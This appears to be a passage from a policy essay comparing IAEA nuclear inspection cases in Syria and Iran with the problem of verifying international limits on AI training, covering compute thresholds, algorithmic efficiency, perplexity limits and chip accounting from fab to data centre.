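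Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the building had been a missile facility and the uranium came from the Israeli weapons. The agency thought the weapons were an unlikely source, given the shape of the particles and how they were spread across the site. The steel and graphite were weaker evidence, because the steel also had other uses and the graphite particles were too small to test for the purity that a reactor needs.

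The agency asked to return, see the debris and visit three other locations allegedly linked to the site. Syria refused, saying that all of them were military and non-nuclear, so it owed no more information. The agency replied that its agreements contain no exception for military locations and again offered to work out ways to protect secrets.

The agency still built a case. The building's dimensions matched those of a North Korean reactor. Pictures taken just after the bombing showed shapes that looked like a reactor hall, shielding and a fuel pond. Two governments had supplied these pictures, and the agency bought a radar image to compare with them.

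The water pipes were especially strong evidence of a reactor. Syria said that the pumps by the river fed a civilian treatment works about five kilometres away, but it connected them to those works only after the bombing. Before then, the system had pipes that could supply the destroyed building, and another pipe carried water from there back to the river, as a reactor's cooling system would.

Syria's atomic energy agency added to the doubts by buying large quantities of barite, a mineral that improves concrete shielding against radiation. The agency said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

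In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It acknowledged that it cannot get absolute proof in such cases and has to draw reasonable inferences. It gave no opinion on the three other locations because it knew too little about them.

The same report records a smaller dispute, which Syria helped to resolve. Inspectors had found unexplained uranium particles at a small research reactor near Damascus. Sampling contradicted Syria's first two explanations, and Syria then admitted to some unreported experiments. In April 2011 it let inspectors visit the plant at Homs where it said the uranium came from. The results were consistent with its account, and the agency returned the matter to routine inspection.

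The Board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2011, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The finding went to the Security Council within days (UN (2011)), but the Council took no action. Civil war had begun, and for over a decade the agency learned little more. In 2024 it was able to take samples at the three other locations, before Bashar al-Assad fell that December. The new government agreed to further visits. In September 2025 the agency told its members that one of the three locations contained processed uranium particles.

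### Iran before 2019

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003 and saw a pilot centrifuge plant and large underground halls under construction.

Iran said it had broken no rule. Under the original version of Code 3.1, a clause in its safeguards arrangements, a state normally had to submit a plant's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and Natanz had not yet received any. This was a tenable defence of Natanz, and the agency then got Iran to accept a stricter version that applies from the decision to build. But the defence did not cover Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had tested centrifuges with unreported uranium. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples there for months while it renovated the building, but they still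 found enriched uranium when they eventually took swipes.

Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, three years after the exiles' announcement. The finding led to a referral to the Security Council in February 2006, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. Iran stopped applying the protocol the same month, then expanded enrichment despite several rounds of sanctions.

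In September 2009 Iran told the agency that it was building another enrichment plant. The plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services already knew of it. Western officials believed that Iran had disclosed the plant because it had learned that they knew. Iran said it had built the plant as insurance against an attack on Natanz. Inspectors had not found Fordow themselves, but they were inside it within about a month.

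Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment and again applied the Additional Protocol. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

### Four undeclared sites in Iran

In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. That September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said publicly that another warehouse, at Turquzabad, stored nuclear equipment. Satellite pictures showed crews scraping the ground there from early November. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and still found several kinds of uranium particles, some from enriched material.

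The IAEA questioned Iran about Turquzabad and three older locations. Iran resisted access to two of the older ones, Varamin and a site near Marivan, until August 2020, after the Board had called on it to cooperate. Both contained processed uranium, although Iran had demolished most of the buildings at Varamin in 2004. The agency concluded that Varamin had been a pilot plant for processing uranium, and that containers from there had ended up at Turquzabad. Some of them left Turquzabad intact in 2018, and the agency does not know where they went.

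The agency did not try to visit the fourth location, Lavisan-Shian. Iran had levelled the site in 2003 and 2004, and inspectors who went there in 2004 arrived too late. The agency assessed that Iranian scientists had drilled a disc of uranium metal there to make flakes for chemical processing. In 2022 it stopped pursuing the matter because further effort seemed unlikely to achieve anything. It later closed the Marivan file as well, after Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles, but it did not change its view of what Iran had done at either place. The agency can therefore close a question while still believing that the state broke the rules.

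Iran denied all of it. It said in 2023 that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find where the particles came from, and that neither Varamin nor Turquzabad had ever been used for nuclear activity or storage. In 2025 it told the IAEA that its security services had found further clues that saboteurs had contaminated the sites. Sabotage is possible in principle, since a small bag of dust would be enough to contaminate a site, but it fits less well with the demolitions, the scraping and the removed containers, for which Iran never gave the agency a credible explanation. Iran had also barred several experienced inspectors in September 2023, as its safeguards agreement formally allowed.

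On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva (2025)). The IAEA's resolution also records that the agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the missing material, mixed it with declared stock or kept it outside safeguards. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Iran reportedly responded to the vote by announcing plans for a new enrichment plant.

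### The strikes and the loss of access

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that the agency stopped its work when the attacks began and soon withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and that Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July.

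In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for bringing inspectors back. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile invoked a clause of the 2015 deal that restored earlier UN demands on Iran, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* describes. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's compliance with those demands and with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared that the Cairo agreement was no longer in force.

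The most pressing question is where Iran's enriched uranium is. The agency estimates that on the eve of the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual for weapons. Rafael Grossi, the agency's current head, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors would normally check such material every month. In early 2026 satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. Iran refused the agency's request to look inside.

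On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In June and September inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. Grossi said in June that a new deal between the United States and Iran gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to admit them (Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026)).

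Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the agency in June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing started. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Iran's main reason for keeping inspectors out is the attacks and the threat of more. In February 2026 it told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would conflict with its essential security. In November it said talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also cited the risk of leaks, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's programme. Its envoy argued that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed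 cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Iran says it will resume its obligations in full once legal and practical conditions allow.

The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but it maintains that nothing in the safeguards agreement lets a state suspend it. Iran's fear has some basis, because the attackers hit plants that Iran had declared. But the attacks cannot explain why Iran stonewalled about Turquzabad and Varamin for years beforehand. They also don't fully explain why inspectors went only to Bushehr in the quarter before November, when the 2025 strikes had left ten other declared facilities undamaged.

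The IAEA's Board complained in June 2026, by 21 votes to 3, that Iran had done nothing in 12 months to remedy its non-compliance. In September it referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The Council met on 27 October, but China and Russia can veto any sanctions, so observers saw the referral as largely symbolic (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). On 13 November the agency repeated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Six days later, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors.

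### Leads, access and consequences

| Case | First lead | Time to a conclusion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | A defector and American intelligence | 3 months from the ceasefire resolution to Iraq's admission | Iraq gave up equipment but hid documents until 1995 |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Foreign intelligence, which was wrong | Just over 3 months to a report of no revived programme | Invasion |
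| North Korea | The IAEA's own samples | 9 months from the mismatch to the finding | Announced withdrawal from the NPT |
| Syria | Foreign intelligence, after the bombing | 3 years from the visit to the finding | No access to the related sites until 2024 |
| Iran, from 2002 | An exiled opposition group | 3 years from the announcement to the finding | End of the Additional Protocol, more enrichment |
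| Iran, from 2019 | Israeli intelligence, by most accounts | 6 years from the first questions to the finding | Plans for a new plant, then war and lost access |

The IAEA found the first sign itself only in North Korea, because the state had declared some plutonium that the agency could sample. In the other cases it depended on outsiders with their own purposes. A government with a secret source may prefer to keep quiet, as happened over Dair Alzour, or it may be badly wrong, as in Iraq. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on outsiders just as much, so it would need the means to check what they told it. The IAEA was able to expose the Niger letters as forgeries because it had real ones to compare them with.

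Lack of access held up most of these investigations more than lack of evidence did. The agency knew which two places it wanted to see at Yongbyon and which three in Syria. When inspectors could go where they liked, as in Iraq, they answered the main question in about three months. Delay can also lead to the loss of evidence. Lavisan-Shian was bare ground by the time inspectors got there, and the reactor fuel at Yongbyon lost much of its value as a record once North Korea unloaded it without inspectors present.

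Findings of non-compliance have a poor record of changing what states do. None of the four in the table produced the access that the Board wanted, and North Korea and Iran became less cooperative. These were hard cases, because a dispute reaches a formal finding only after milder methods have failed. Blix noted that states often make mistakes in their reports and that inspectors normally clear them up. South Africa, which had already dismantled its bombs, chose to cooperate. Exposure may also influence a state before any finding. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran ended its organised weapons programme in 2003, the year after the exiles' announcement, although the invasion of neighbouring Iraq may have influenced Iran as much.

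Baker is more optimistic about the system as a whole and finds no known major failure of the strongest safeguards, under which a state also applies the Additional Protocol. A plant that nobody has found would not count against that record, however. States can also stop applying the Protocol, as Iran did in 2021.

The timing is the most worrying part of this record for AI. The quickest finding against an unwilling state took nine months, whereas 20,000 chips would finish the training run described at the start in seven or eight weeks. Inspectors could still find uranium at Turquzabad three months after the scraping began, but AI inspectors could not count on traces lasting that long.

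## How much computing a violation needs and how quickly it could finish

Before an inspectorate can plan its searches, it must decide how small a violation it needs to catch, and how soon. The IAEA decided both for nuclear material in the 1970s, and those decisions still determine how often inspectors visit a plant.

### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). The Nagasaki bomb contained only about six kilograms of plutonium, but the agency's figure allows for losses in processing and machining and assumes a country is making its first bomb. Thomas Cochran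 and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that a skilled designer could manage with about one kilogram, but the agency kept its figure.

The timeliness goals set how quickly the agency should notice that a significant quantity has gone missing. They are based on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb components if it had prepared everything else in advance. This is about seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and up to a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs more enrichment. The goals are of the same order: one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is a compromise to limit costs, since a well-prepared state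 could finish its metal components within the month.

For AI, the closest equivalents, though loose ones, are a compute threshold for the significant quantity and the length of the training run for the conversion time. The nuclear quantity is based on physics, but nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty in choosing deliberately low thresholds for their draft agreement. A half-built bomb is also useless, whereas developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a violator whom inspectors stopped halfway through would still have a copy, which may be nearly as good as the finished model.

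### How long a training run takes

The length of a run follows from its size and the hardware:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves on average. A competent developer might reach 40 per cent. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would then take

10^26 / (100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

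or about 29 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 2,000 H100s would take 12.6 million seconds, just under five months.

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the servers, network and cooling. The larger project would need about 140 megawatts and the smaller one 2.8. The company Crusoe planned the campus that OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas, for about 1,200 megawatts, roughly eight times what the larger project would need. The smaller one would use about as much electricity as 2,300 American homes, which is normal for a factory or a large hospital. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a violator who could get them would need less power for either project.

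The H100-year, the work that one H100 does in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, is a useful unit for the size of a run. The last two rows below use the thresholds of Scher and colleagues, who would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

| Size of run | H100-years | One way to do it | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 100,000 chips for 29 days | 140 megawatts |
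| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 2,000 chips for almost 5 months | 2.8 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 200 chips for almost 5 months | 280 kilowatts |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.8 | One server with 8 chips for 5 weeks | 11 kilowatts |

A violator can choose between a large, fast project and a small, slow one, because both need the same number of H100-years. The large project is easier to see but gives inspectors less time. If inspectors visited every month, as the IAEA does for highly enriched uranium, the 29-day run could start after one visit and finish before the next. Inspectors who knew the site's location would visit four or five times during the slower run.

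Even a goal of detecting violations within one month might be too slow for AI, given how long the IAEA has had to wait for access to suspected sites. To stop a five-month training run, an AI inspectorate would need its first sign of it near the start. It would probably have to find the chips for a one-month run before training began.

### Why a fixed threshold wears out

The table gives amounts of computation, but the same amount produces increasingly capable models as developers find better model designs, training settings and data. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from many tests on a single scale to compare models released at different times. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means that matching a given model takes about a sixth as much computation a year later.

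If the gain is *g* per year, a model that takes *C* operations today will take *C* / *g*^*t* after *t* years. At a sixfold gain, the requirement falls by a factor of 216 in three years. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 4.6 × 10^23, which is 37 H100-years, or about 460 chips for a month. That is below even the 10^24 limit of Scher and colleagues. If the threshold stayed fixed at 10^26 FLOP, a developer staying just under it in three years' time could train a model that would take more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP today.

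Efficiency gains can also let a violator finish sooner by waiting before starting to train. With 2,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take four years. If the violator instead waited a year and then used the better methods, the same model would take eight months to train, and the project would finish 20 months from now instead of 48. A small hidden stock of chips therefore becomes more dangerous over time, even if unused, provided the violator can learn the new methods.

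The sixfold figure is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44 times over six years, or only 1.9 times a year. At that rate, three years of progress would reduce the computing needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

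However, their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than the large run above. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little, or even do harm, in small runs and help more as runs grow, so small experiments may understate progress at the frontier. This is mildly good news for inspectors, because a covert project with a few hundred chips would not get the full benefit of methods invented for a hundred thousand. The finding about data is less comforting, since the violator can download a good public data set.

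The pace may also have changed in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the AI evaluator METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

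This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster, because the data come from one company and loss also falls when a developer uses more computation. gw (2026) suggests instead, in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. That seems plausible, and it would make the jump a one-off. Even a one-off jump would be a problem for an inspectorate, because a threshold based on the average pace of 2022 to 2025 would have become outdated within months.

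Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave more direct evidence on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. An inspectorate therefore can't infer the size of a training run from a model's abilities, at least not with the methods outside analysts have been using.

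A cluster of 25,000 H100s drawing 35 megawatts could train such a model, at 10^26 FLOP, in under four months. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation. The post singles out Plan A, a proposal to publish new algorithms on the assumption that authorities were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more, and guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one of them. He added that if newer methods are about three times as efficient, repeating that training would still take about 10^26 FLOP. His figures are guesses, but even if they are right, the strongest models would be only slightly harder for a covert project to train.

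### Computation outside pretraining

A rule that counted only pretraining would miss much of what makes models capable. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes the usual six. If the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier generated a trillion tokens of attempts and was trained on all of them, this would add 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 9 per cent of the computing used for its pretraining.

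Training after pretraining can improve a model out of proportion to the computing it uses. Kaplan compared three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose pretraining losses were almost identical, at 0.902 to 0.904. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses, which scored 130, 133 and 140. A violator could therefore pretrain a model legally, declare it, and secretly carry out the later training that makes it more capable.

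Synthetic data, which one model writes and a developer uses to train another, raises a similar accounting problem. Writing ten trillion tokens with the 400-billion-parameter model would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP, none of it in the new model's own training run. An agreement could count this computing towards the total, as it could count reinforcement learning, but inspectors would then have to find out what every large batch of generated text was for.

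Computation can also contribute to a violation without training any model directly. Thousands of copies of an AI system can write code, propose better training methods and test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

where the labour may be human or artificial. Ten times as much labour with the same computation makes progress about 3.5 times faster, and ten times as much of both makes it ten times faster. Tadepalli concludes that the growth of research computation explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which favours rules that restrict it. The exponents are an assumption, but the argument shows why a limit on single runs might not slow progress much. A laboratory could carry out ten thousand experiments, each far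 below the threshold, and use the results to make its one large run smaller.

### Copying or stealing a model

A state that wants a forbidden model might steal one instead of training it, which would produce none of the warning signs of a large training run. The example model takes up 800 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second internet connection could transfer in about 11 minutes. The state would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

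Some strong models are free to download. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, both above the level at which they would ban new training. The agreement they propose could stop anyone from training such models again, but not from using existing copies. A violator could start from one of these and use much less computation to improve it with reinforcement learning. This might be legal if the threshold counted only the new computation. But if the threshold also included the original developer's computation, a hobbyist who adjusted a published model on one chip would be in breach.

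The IAEA has a similar gap, since a state that bought or stole a finished bomb would not need to divert material from its reactors. Governments that own nuclear weapons are responsible for protecting them. Developers would likewise have to guard their models, and an agreement could set security standards, but an inspectorate that looks for training runs could not be relied on to notice a theft.

### Lowering the threshold and restricting research

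The parties could respond to efficiency gains by lowering the threshold over time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the threshold would have to fall tenfold about every 15 months to keep the ability of models trained below it constant. The parties could agree on a schedule in advance or let a technical body adjust the figure. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for changes after the agreement takes effect.

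Lowering the threshold would soon bring in people whom nobody suspects. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers a handful of companies, but 10^24 would cover a university with 200 chips, and 10^22 anyone with a single good server. The inspectorate would have to watch more places each year while the signs of a violation became harder to detect. A schedule could also lower the threshold too quickly or too slowly, as the estimates of 1.9 and six show, and each reduction would give a reluctant party another chance to object.

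Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, or that would make the agreement harder to verify. If this worked, the yearly gain would shrink and a fixed threshold would last longer. Because research can happen in an ordinary office, they would check compliance with interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. The largest of Patel and Han's experiments, at 10^19 FLOP, would occupy one H100 for about seven hours. A ban would probably do more against methods whose benefits appear only in large runs, because researchers would need many chips to test them. It would do little against a state that quietly collected better data. Somebody would also have to decide which research to forbid, when the same discovery may make a chatbot cheaper and a dangerous model easier to train.

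A narrower idea is to restrict the use of AI in AI research. Faisal describes Dario Amodei's proposal that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before they use it for this work. That could slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. The rule would be difficult for an inspector to check, because the chips would be generating text either way and only the content of that text would reveal a breach.

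### Limits based on perplexity

Other proposals would limit what a model can do, however much computation went into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for perplexity as a measure that developers could share. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, describes how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of two means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

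On OpenAI's test, which uses the company's unpublished code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the recent pace, compared with almost three years at the pace before February 2026.

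Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, each to be passed only with adequate safeguards in place. Unlike a compute threshold, such limits are not weakened by better training methods. If a new algorithm lowers the loss for the same amount of compute, the model reaches the limit sooner.

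Kaplan supports sharing the figures but objects to relying on them. Loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, as the scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show. GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 was lower than that of any of those three, yet it scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have blocked it but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, and that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another objection from Anthropic's reply, that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train. They might then cross the limit with a larger jump than its designers had in mind.

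Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Each company uses its own test data, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that scores also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Inspectors could solve part of this problem by choosing a secret set of texts, running every declared model on it and measuring loss per character, but they would need access to the models. Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier in their essay, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

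Kaplan would replace the single measure with several: a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the results. This addresses most of the objections to perplexity, but it only works if someone submits the model for testing. A government training a model in secret will not submit it, so a capability limit can define what counts as a violation but does not help detect one.

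### Limiting the number of chips

Pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and automated research all need chips, so an agreement could limit how many a party holds outside monitored sites, whatever their stated purpose. A thousand undeclared H100s can perform at most about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. An inspectorate could use this calculation to set something close to the "significant quantity" used in nuclear inspection, in this case the number of missing chips that would let a violator finish a forbidden run before anyone was likely to notice. Kaplan, who emphasises algorithms, still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

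A limit on missing chips would have to count them in H100-equivalents, and it would not help against a stolen model that needs only a few chips to run. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improve. If 1,000 missing chips are tolerable today and algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the equivalent number after three years is fewer than five. At the slower rate implied by Patel and Han's experiments, it is about 150.

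## Accounting for AI chips from factory to data centre

Inspectors can tell that chips are missing only if they know how many there should be. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards and relying less on searches for hidden buildings. They think a state could split a training run across many sites, each with about 5,000 chips and drawing around six megawatts, and hide all of them. Starting from buildings would also waste effort, because AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centre electricity use when they wrote. Inspectors would visit many halls with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. New advanced chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. Scher and Thiergart would still search for buildings, and expect this to work better for sites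 with more than 50,000 chips.

Baker and colleagues also prefer to account for chips, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up too little space to trace. They would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few.

### From lithography machine to owner

Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest patterns on silicon wafers, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells them. The machines need ASML's spare parts and engineers, so an inspectorate could use the company's service records to identify the plants that can make the most advanced chips, but not to count the chips each plant had made. It would also miss Chinese plants that have made AI chips with older deep ultraviolet machines, which are far more common.

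The fabrication plant, or fab, turns wafers into chips. A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, and some of these are always defective. Inspectors could count wafers fairly easily, but they would also need to check the plant's defect figures. A manager who got 50 good chips from each wafer and reported 48 could divert 4 per cent of the good chips by recording them as scrap. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues guards against this by treating broken and surplus chips as working ones until the international body has certified their destruction.

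TSMC's most advanced plants are mostly in Taiwan, which is not a member of the UN and is claimed by China. This complicates international inspection but may not prevent it, since the IAEA already inspects nuclear sites on the island under a special arrangement.

A chipmaker may also know exactly how many chips it has made but be wrong about who will get them. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. US officials later put the number of such chips at more than two million.

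Shipments of high-bandwidth memory provide an independent check on the fabs' figures. This memory comes in stacks that sit beside the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. An H100 uses five stacks. If the memory makers had shipped five million stacks for H100s and the fabs had reported only 900,000 of the chips, half a million stacks would be unaccounted for. They might be in a warehouse or in 100,000 unreported chips. US export rules already cover memory that moves more than two gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

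At the packaging plant, workers join the processor to its memory, which completes the AI chip. This is a natural point to enter the chip's serial number in a register. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that every high-performance chip be registered at manufacture and that customs officers compare shipments with the register.

A chip register would need a careful definition of a high-performance chip. After the United States barred sales of the A100 and H100 to China in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall just outside the rule. A register with a similar cut-off would encourage chipmakers to do the same.

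Up to this point, a handful of companies hold the records. Manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro then put the chips into servers, usually eight to a server, and some of the servers pass through distributors to resellers. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a few major distributors supplying small resellers scattered around the world, and consider it infeasible to follow every chip's full paper trail. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give each seller a reason to be careful about its customers.

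The chips' final owners, mostly cloud companies and AI developers, could declare which chips they hold. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive than declaring what the chips compute. They acknowledge that an attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent may reassure governments less now that Iran's declared nuclear plants have been bombed.

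### The material balance

Inspectors compare a nuclear plant's accounts with its measured closing stock through a simple equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The shortfall can be large even without any sign of theft. In 2003 Japan announced that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had produced 206 kilograms less plutonium than expected since 1977. This was about 3 per cent of the total, and 25 times the amount that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Nobody showed that anyone had taken it, and Japan later cut the figure to 59 kilograms after recalculating how much had been lost in waste and how much there had been to begin with.

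For chips, suppose a country starts the year with the equivalent of 2 million H100s. It receives 900,000 more, exports 150,000 and destroys 50,000 under supervision. It should then have 2.7 million, but the count finds 2,688,000:

2,000,000 + 900,000 − 200,000 − 2,688,000 = 12,000

The 12,000 missing chips could carry out a training run of 10^26 FLOP in eight months, but they might just have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of hardware faults. At that rate, a stock of 2.7 million would lose about 12,000 a year. If operators threw broken chips away without reporting it, ordinary failures could explain the whole shortfall or hide a theft of the same size.

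A 1 per cent error in counting this stock would amount to 27,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three and a half months, or a 10^24 FLOP run in about a day.

The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If the standard error of the balance is 1 per cent, and inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss and only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 89,000 chips. That many chips could complete the larger run in 33 days. To detect a loss of 1,000 chips with the same confidence, inspectors would need a standard error of about 300 chips, or roughly one in 9,000.

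Such accuracy would be impossible for plutonium in solution, but chips are separate objects with serial numbers. In principle the balance could be exactly zero every year, and inspectors could test the register by checking a random sample. If 27,000 of 2.7 million registered chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, but if only 1,000 were missing, the sample would need to be about 8,100.

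Avellar and Grunewald suggest that a regulator pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to post those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate, which would inspect and return them. The short deadline would make it hard to fetch a chip from another country. The scheme would work less well against a state that had moved chips to a secret site within its own borders, because someone could fetch them by road in time.

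### Chips that already exist

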